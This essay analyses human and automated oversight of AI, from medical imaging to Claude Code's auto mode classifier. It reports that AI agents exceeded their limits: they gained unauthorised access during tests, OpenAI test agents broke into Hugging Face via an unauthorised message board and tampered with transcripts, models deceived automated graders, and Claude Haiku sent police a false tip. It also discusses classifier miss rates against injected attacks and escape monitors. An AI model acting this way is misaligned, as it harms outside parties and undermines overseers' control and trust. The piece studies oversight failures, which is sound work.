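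*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes a Spanish trial in which AI cleared low-risk examinations without a radiologist. Each of the 31,301 women had her images assessed both ways, by two radiologists as usual and by the AI system with radiologists reading only the examinations it did not clear. The AI method cut radiologists' workload by 64% and found 15% more cancers. It also recalled 15% more women, too large a rise to meet the trial's standard. Each recall means another appointment and more tests, so extra work in the clinic offsets some of the effort saved.

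According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists in such a system would read fewer normal images and more complex or ambiguous ones. Reading time may then fall by a smaller percentage than the number of readings. Suppose 64 of 100 readings are easy and take 30 seconds each, while the other 36 take two minutes each. Removing the easy ones cuts the number of readings by 64% but the reading time by only 31%. The remaining work may also be more tiring, because the radiologist no longer has easy images between the hard ones.

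AI can also create work for other departments. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI-assisted colonoscopy led doctors to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which may raise pathology costs without preventing cancer. A study that measured only the colonoscopist's time would not count any added pathology work.

### Auto mode in everyday use

In Claude Code's auto mode, AI makes most of the decisions and people see the exceptions. A classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code resumes asking the user to approve actions. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

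Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. That means 89% fewer interruptions over the same running time.

Some of the saved attention probably goes into reviewing more finished work. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). These users may already have been more productive, so auto mode may not have caused the whole increase. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests in the morning. Nobody had to approve the agent's commands overnight, but someone still had to judge whether the three changes were good.

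Users also have to set rules for the classifier and decide when not to rely on it. Nuro's engineers ban the most dangerous commands. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. At the payroll software company Gusto, one engineer checks every step by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers for publication, so their accounts illustrate the new work but don't show how long it takes a typical team.

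The classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of one Gusto team's sessions. The team took this as a sign that the classifier was useful, but the figure does not show how many blocks were correct or how many dangerous actions the classifier allowed. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of both blocked and allowed actions.

The classifier itself needs regular testing. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An update can therefore introduce new failures while fixing old ones, and a team that tests only for the old failures will not find the new ones.

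In another test, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude through malicious content in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, even with permission checks switched off, such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the result reflects the models' own resistance much more than any protection from the classifier.

### Comparing flagged sessions

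Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). This comparison calls for caution because people use the two modes differently and because of how Anthropic selected the sessions.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the rate of harm across all sessions, which can be different.

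| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 72 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Serious harm per 100,000 sessions | 63 | 72 |

Here auto mode looks much safer among flagged sessions but causes slightly more harm overall. This could happen if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example because those sessions run longer. Auto mode sessions could also be less likely to be flagged, in which case the true advantage is larger than the published one. Anthropic did not report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged, so nobody outside the company can tell which is the case.

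Longer sessions also complicate the comparison. If an auto mode session contains several times as many actions, an equal rate of harm per session would mean a much lower rate per action. Ideally, an organisation would randomly assign similar jobs to the two modes and compare harm per unit of completed work.

The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. The model that graded the harm may also miss the same kinds of danger as the classifier. Having people grade a random sample without knowing which mode produced each session would help settle whether it does.

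### What people added to the classifier

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, both the tester and the classifier judged each dangerous command. The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

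If either the classifier or a person could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943. Adding the person would therefore have raised the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5.2% of those it missed. If the testers' judgements had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of six. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Some commands were probably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

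Attentive experts might add much more than the testers, most of whom seem not to have read the command. An engineer who knows the company's systems may recognise that a harmless-looking command points at the live database, which the classifier may be unable to detect. If experts caught half of the commands that the classifier missed, the combined rate would rise to 94.5%.

To do that, though, the experts would have to read everything the classifier allowed, and nearly all of it would be harmless. At 6,000 actions an hour, this would bring back the workload the classifier was supposed to remove. It makes more sense to reserve experts for actions where a mistake would do serious harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

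The combined rate is also based on the assumption that people behave the same way with a classifier as without one. Someone who knows that software has already checked a command may read it less carefully. But a person who sees three prompts a day may read each more carefully than one who sees 300.

### When AI advises and a person decides

Access to good advice from an AI does not guarantee that a person will make good decisions. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to the AI model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the doctors gained so little, but some may have asked the wrong questions or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

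A broader analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks tended to show gains. The systems in these experiments are now old, but better AI outperforms people at more tasks, which makes the cases where combining them hurts more common.

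A reviewer can make good advice worse by overruling correct answers too often. Suppose an AI system gets 92 of 100 cases right and a reviewer overrules it ten times. If three of the overruled answers were wrong and seven were right, the final score is 92 + 3 − 7 = 88. To improve the result, the reviewer has to overrule more wrong answers than right ones. When only eight of the 100 answers are wrong, the reviewer needs a good sense of which ones they are.

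Reviewers, even experienced ones, can also follow bad advice. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than in real use, and the decisions had no consequences for patients, so the experiment does not show how often bad advice misleads radiologists in clinics.

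Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those given deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those given ordinary ones. The course may still have reduced the effect, since the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison.

AI can also look for faults instead of recommending an answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 paper from OpenAI, reported that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than contractors paid to review it. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The contractors therefore spent less effort finding bugs and more deciding which reported bugs were real.

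Whether AI-assisted review saves time depends on the quality of the criticism. If an AI reviewer leaves ten comments on a code change and each takes two minutes to check, a developer spends 20 minutes on them. This saves time if the comments reveal three serious faults that would have taken an hour to find. If none of the comments is right, the developer has lost 20 minutes and may read the next ten less carefully, just as nurses become less attentive to alarms after many false ones.

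Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can check its output quickly. A radiologist can inspect a marked area in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the results from both mammography and the GPT-4 trial. It also suggests designing AI code reviewers to provide a failing test, which a developer can check in seconds, rather than a comment that the program may mishandle refunds, which the developer would have to investigate.

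Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own view before they see the AI's, so that its answer does not anchor theirs. Radiologists in the MASAI trial did something similar when they read each image before turning on the AI's marks. This improves accuracy but saves no time on each item, because the person still has to do the whole review.

### Errors that the agent and its reviewer share

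Many teams now have one AI agent review another's work. Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 10% do when they miss the same faults.

The useful measure of a second reviewer is the share of faults it catches among those the first one missed. In Anthropic's experiment, this share was 5.2% for the testers, well below their overall catch rate of 13.6%. An organisation can measure this share by planting faults, running both reviewers on the same items and counting the faults that only one of them catches.

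An agent and an AI reviewer have learned from similar data, and they may also be the same model or work from the same incomplete instructions. If a specification doesn't cover whether refunds reduce a customer's balance, an agent may assume that they don't and write both the code and the tests on that assumption. A reviewer that makes the same assumption will find that the code, the tests and the specification all agree.

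Errors shared by the agent and the AI reviewer are especially harmful when software escalates only the cases where the two disagree. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and the reviewer objects to 90 of them, which people then examine. Giving people more time can improve their decisions about those 90, but it doesn't help them catch the other ten, which never reach them.

Reviewers can also repeat the AI's errors. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

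It may help to use a different model as the reviewer, or to give the reviewer information the agent lacked, such as the customer's original request. Tests written before the agent started are also less likely to repeat its assumptions. Random checks should still include cases where the agent and reviewer agreed.

### Whether delegation erodes skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on AI gradually makes people worse at overseeing it. People keep their judgement sharp by doing the work, and an agent does much of it for them. They also lose situation awareness when they only approve the work. Newcomers may never acquire the skill. The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails.

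The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes the same argument with the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. The lawyer may lose the ability to notice a missing clause. The article proposes asking whether the overseer could still do the job without AI. This is a sensible question, but an overseer may not need to be able to do the whole job to recognise a bad result, just as an editor can spot a weak chapter in a novel they couldn't have written.

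Direct evidence of lost skill comes mostly from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible polyps on the screen. In a Polish study described by Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures during the three months before their clinics introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of procedures done without AI. The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors, so differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some of the drop.

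In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after giving it up. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
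|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's performance was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but they did not clearly keep the gain.

The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a modest improvement to a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The studies also used different measures, and the Norwegian one leaves out most growths of 5 millimetres or less. In an earlier trial, much of AI's benefit came from adenomas that small. If doctors had become worse at finding only the smallest growths, the Norwegian study would probably have missed it.

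Both studies followed doctors who still did the procedure themselves. An overseer who only approves an agent's work gets less practice, so skill may fade faster. No one has measured this directly over several years. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports from developers who find it hard to stay engaged, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with AI had weaker connectivity between brain regions. Neither shows that people became worse at catching an agent's faults.

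Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The Norwegian results give the objection some support, since months of AI use left no measurable loss. But those doctors used the same kind of tool throughout, while someone overseeing coding agents may have to learn a new model's weaknesses several times a year.

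A second objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that people may trust an explanation without checking it and that no display can eliminate fatigue or replace missing expertise. Auto mode strongly supports the objection, because its classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But the classifier does this by taking over users' decisions, which leaves them with less practice at making those decisions.

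The last objection is that people will not need to oversee AI once it reliably does what they want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability and that current rules require human oversight. They also doubt that training on people's approval will make AI reliable, because tired reviewers approve fluent and confident work whether or not it is right. Before training on approvals, a developer could reduce that risk by checking them against an independent measure, such as planted faults.

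Some loss of skill may be acceptable if the AI more than makes up for it. In one randomised trial, software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor whose detection rate rose 14 percentage points with AI and fell six without it would still find more adenomas overall, provided the software was nearly always available. The lost skill would matter when the software failed or missed something the doctor would once have seen, and in the oversight of AI agents, those are the cases in which the organisation is relying on a person.

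Regular practice without AI is the most obvious protection against skill loss. If each reviewer spends half a day a week doing the work unaided, the team gives up a tenth of its review capacity. The team could also test for skill loss in those sessions by planting faults and tracking how many reviewers catch over time. If the catch rate stays steady for a year, the team can probably practise less, and if it falls, the team will find out before it needs that skill to catch a real failure.

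## How overloaded oversight could let severe failures through

Most missed reviews do little damage. For overload to end in severe harm, an agent has to attempt something dangerous, the reviewer has to miss it, every other safeguard has to fail, and the harm has to be impossible to undo. The expected number of such harms in a day is the product of these steps:

H = N × b × (1 − q) × g × u

Here N is the number of actions that people or software review in a day, b is the share of them that are dangerous, and q is the share of dangerous actions that review catches. g is the chance that nothing else stops a dangerous action that review misses, and u is the chance that nobody can repair the resulting harm. Overload mainly lowers q.

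### Evidence for each link

Agents do attempt dangerous actions, at rates that depend heavily on the setting. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, or records of a model's work, that found four such incidents, about one per 120 million transcripts. Three of the four came from a set of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. A company that used its overall average for b would greatly underestimate the danger from its riskiest agents.

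In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while a classifier blocked 89%. The experiment is strong evidence that reviewers miss dangerous actions, but weaker evidence that overload causes the misses, because most testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early in a session.

Researchers know much less about g, because a safeguard that works often leaves no incident to study. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, concludes that agent failures carry distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a person still has to act on it and may decide not to. An agent carries out the action itself, which removes that chance to stop the harm.

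People can undo some harm if they notice it in time, but other harm is permanent from the start. For example, a company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but it can never be sure of recovering every copy of stolen data.

### How many dangerous actions get through

Suppose an organisation reviews 100,000 actions a day and 10 of them are dangerous. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, about 8.6 of the 10 get through. At the classifier's rate, about 1.1 do. Over a year, that is roughly 3,150 missed dangerous actions compared with 400. The table shows how the result changes with the base rate.

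| Dangerous actions per 100,000 | Missed per day at 13.6% | Missed per day at 89% | Chance that at least one gets past the 89% check in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 11% |
| 10 | 8.6 | 1.1 | 69% |
| 100 | 86 | 11 | More than 99.9% |

The figures for people may be too optimistic, because dangerous commands were much more common in the experiment than one action in 10,000, and people tend to catch a smaller share of problems when they are rare. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts caught 5% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, 9.5 of the 10 dangerous actions would get through. Reviewing all 100,000 actions at 20 seconds each would also occupy about 70 people for eight hours without a break.

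Severity can matter more than the number of misses. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 missed actions cost $1,000 each to put right, and the other costs $10 million. At the testers' catch rate, the average loss is about $95,000 a day, and more than 90% of it comes from the $10 million misses, which occur about every 116 days. At the classifier's catch rate, they occur about every two and a half years. But if the classifier catches only half of the most severe actions, $10 million misses occur every 200 days, even though its overall catch rate stays close to 89%. An organisation therefore needs to measure the catch rate for severe actions separately.

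If other safeguards stop 90% of the dangerous actions that review misses, and people can repair 90% of the remaining harms, lasting harm occurs about every 12 days at the testers' catch rate and every 91 days at the classifier's. Switching from the testers to the classifier cuts lasting harm by 87%. Keeping backups that let people repair 90% of otherwise permanent harms cuts it by 90%, even if review doesn't improve. But backups can't undo a data leak or a message that someone has already read.

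### When many agents fail together

Related misses change the risk without changing these averages. Agents that share a model tend to respond alike to the same situation, and a classifier that misses a dangerous action once will probably miss it again. The table compares two extremes for a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous actions, when there are 10 such actions a day.

| | Ten unrelated actions | Ten copies of the same mistake |
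|---|---|---|
| Average number missed per day | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Days with no misses | 31% | 89% |
| Days when all ten get through | Fewer than one in a billion | 11% |

A one-week trial would almost certainly reveal a miss if the actions were unrelated, but if they were identical, it would have a 44% chance of revealing none. The organisation might then conclude that its classifier was perfect. Ten failures at once may also overwhelm staff who could have repaired one.

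Real failures do cluster. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents shared a model, but they also influenced one another, and many had the same kind of impossible task. According to OpenAI, 93% of the test tasks the agents discussed came from the 22% of tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

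Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests that one outside partner had built, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. An organisation estimating how bad its worst day could be should therefore count the models, tasks and settings its agents share, as well as the agents themselves.

### What people noticed before the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records what its staff saw before and after.

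| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incidents did not know about the message board or grasp its importance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
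| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and restricted access, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to the break-in |

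OpenAI staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, again two weeks before it, and again six days before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

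Overload does not explain this sequence very well. On 27 June people read and investigated the alert, correctly identified the test behind it, and decided to let the test continue. More reading time might not have changed that decision. The team that saw the problem in May also had information that the responders in July needed. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings. It has since promised clearer rules on when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

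The lack of monitoring explains more of what happened. OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it concluded this in hindsight, after studying exactly this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had let the test continue after the alert in June.

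Lack of attention may still have played a part. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, when fewer people usually work, and the break-in began on a Saturday. This may be a coincidence. Hugging Face also seems to have found its own response too slow. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". OpenAI has not said how many other alerts its on-call staff were handling. METR did not examine OpenAI's response, so nobody outside the company has confirmed who noticed what.

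The new procedure depends less on a responder's judgement under pressure. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test would continue unless someone made a case for stopping it. Under the new rule, a responder with too much to investigate will pause the work by default. If most alerts turn out to be false, though, the pauses will delay work needlessly, and staff may start dismissing alerts too quickly.

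A shortage of human attention clearly limited the investigation afterwards. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. Reading them at ten seconds each would have taken about 194 hours, and three people working eight-hour days have only 144 hours in six days. They also had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

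### The false police tip

The other incident did much less harm but took longer to come to light. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) puts the delay in detecting and reporting the tip at two months and says the police called it "unacceptable".

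The model submitted the false murder tip during an automated test in which apparently nobody had the job of approving each action, so overload probably did not let it through. The instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. An attentive reviewer with the same instructions might also have allowed the form, though most people would presumably have recognised that a false murder tip was wrong. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

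The website's records had the tip marked as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic reports in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal impact. If the tip had reached a detective, 81 days would have been long enough to waste a lot of police time before anyone corrected it.

Limited attention more plausibly explains the delay than the tip itself. Anthropic has far more transcripts than its staff could read. Its search of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At a minute each, reviewing those would take one person about 77 years of full-time work, so the company had Claude review them instead.

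Even a very accurate AI classifier can miss an incident if nobody gives it the right records. Anthropic first relied on an AI-run search of a smaller set of transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. That search left out a group of transcripts containing a break-in from January 2026. Anthropic identified the missing group only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR.

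### The pressure to cut review

Human review slows work, so a company that waits for it may lose business to a competitor that doesn't. The firm that pushed its developers to produce more with AI has already reduced human review, and so has Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, which handed almost all code review to agents.

Such choices can make sense when the company bears the full cost of its mistakes. But OpenAI's tests harmed Hugging Face, and Anthropic's test could have wasted the time of the Philadelphia police. If a company pays only a share s of the loss L from a dangerous action, the earlier rule for when a review is worth its cost k becomes

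p > k / (q × s × L)

where p is the probability that the action is dangerous. With a perfect reviewer and a missed danger that costs 50 times as much as a review, the cutoff rises from 2% to 8% for a company that bears only a quarter of the loss. The company would then leave out many reviews that would be worthwhile for everyone affected. Reputational damage, lawsuits and fines raise s and so lower the cutoff.

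It is hard to show that competition caused any particular decision. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after finding the 5 July compromise, but it had rebuilt the affected service and may have thought the problem was solved. The downsides of slowing down are easier to document. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company reported "significant cost and delays" to its research.

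OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's decision to turn off internet access show that competing companies can choose to slow down, but both did so only after incidents they had to explain publicly. Before an incident, companies see the time and effort that review takes every day, but they don't see the harms it prevents.

### Who should make the final check

EU lawmakers gave people a central role in the AI Act's oversight duty. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person has to remain the final safeguard because nobody has shown that AI is reliable enough to work without one. A person may know things about a customer or a project that are not in any record, and someone has to be accountable for a decision that could ruin a business or kill someone. Human review may also be harder to game. OpenAI found that its models' attempts at deception during the tests targeted automated graders, with little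 sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. This is weak evidence because the models may not have expected a person to check.

The testers' low catch rate is a reason not to have people approve every action, though people could still examine a few carefully. One person who spends 70% of an eight-hour day on checks, at ten minutes each, could review about 34 irreversible actions. An organisation with thousands of such actions would need a large staff or fewer agents. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the EU approach suits systems that companies design to run largely without people.

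Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly favour having people set limits and audit the results while machines check individual actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a testing environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who can investigate without having to keep pace with the agent. OpenAI wants safeguards that work as fast as its agents, and eventually automatic shutdown for severe problems. The Hugging Face intrusion shows why speed matters. The intruders went from compromising one server process to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours, mostly overnight on a weekend.

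This arrangement should also catch more dangerous actions. A classifier that matched its result in Anthropic's experiment would let through 1.1 a day instead of 8.6. Yet the two incidents show how the arrangement can fail. OpenAI had capable monitors but did not run them on the tests that mattered, and Anthropic's first search left out transcripts it should have included. Audits therefore have to cover material that the automated checks were never run on, as well as what those checks allowed. Audits also need accurate records. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell agents and would benefit commercially if customers needed fewer reviewers.

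The remaining option is to limit the work, so that organisations deploy agents no faster than their capacity to review them grows. Naito would cap reviewers' hours and let excess work wait, and the Gradient Institute would pause low-priority agents when reviewers have too much to do. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the institute argues that running many agents safely depends mainly on whether an organisation's governance can keep pace with them. Similarly, OpenAI says of its own research that it may need to slow the growth of its models' capabilities so that safeguards stay ahead.

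This approach does not require anyone to trust an untested reviewer, and a queue is much easier to notice than a missed danger. But it also delays useful work, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. A rule for all companies would avoid that disadvantage, but regulators would have to decide how much machine checks count towards review capacity. If they count fully, a company could expand as soon as it bought more computing power.

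Measuring misses instead of capacity would give regulators a stricter test. Suppose a company increases its agents' actions from 100,000 to a million a day, and the share that is dangerous stays the same. To keep misses at 1.1 a day, the company would have to raise its catch rate from 89% to 98.9%. A company that could not show this improvement in tests with planted faults would have to expand more slowly or give its agents less dangerous work.
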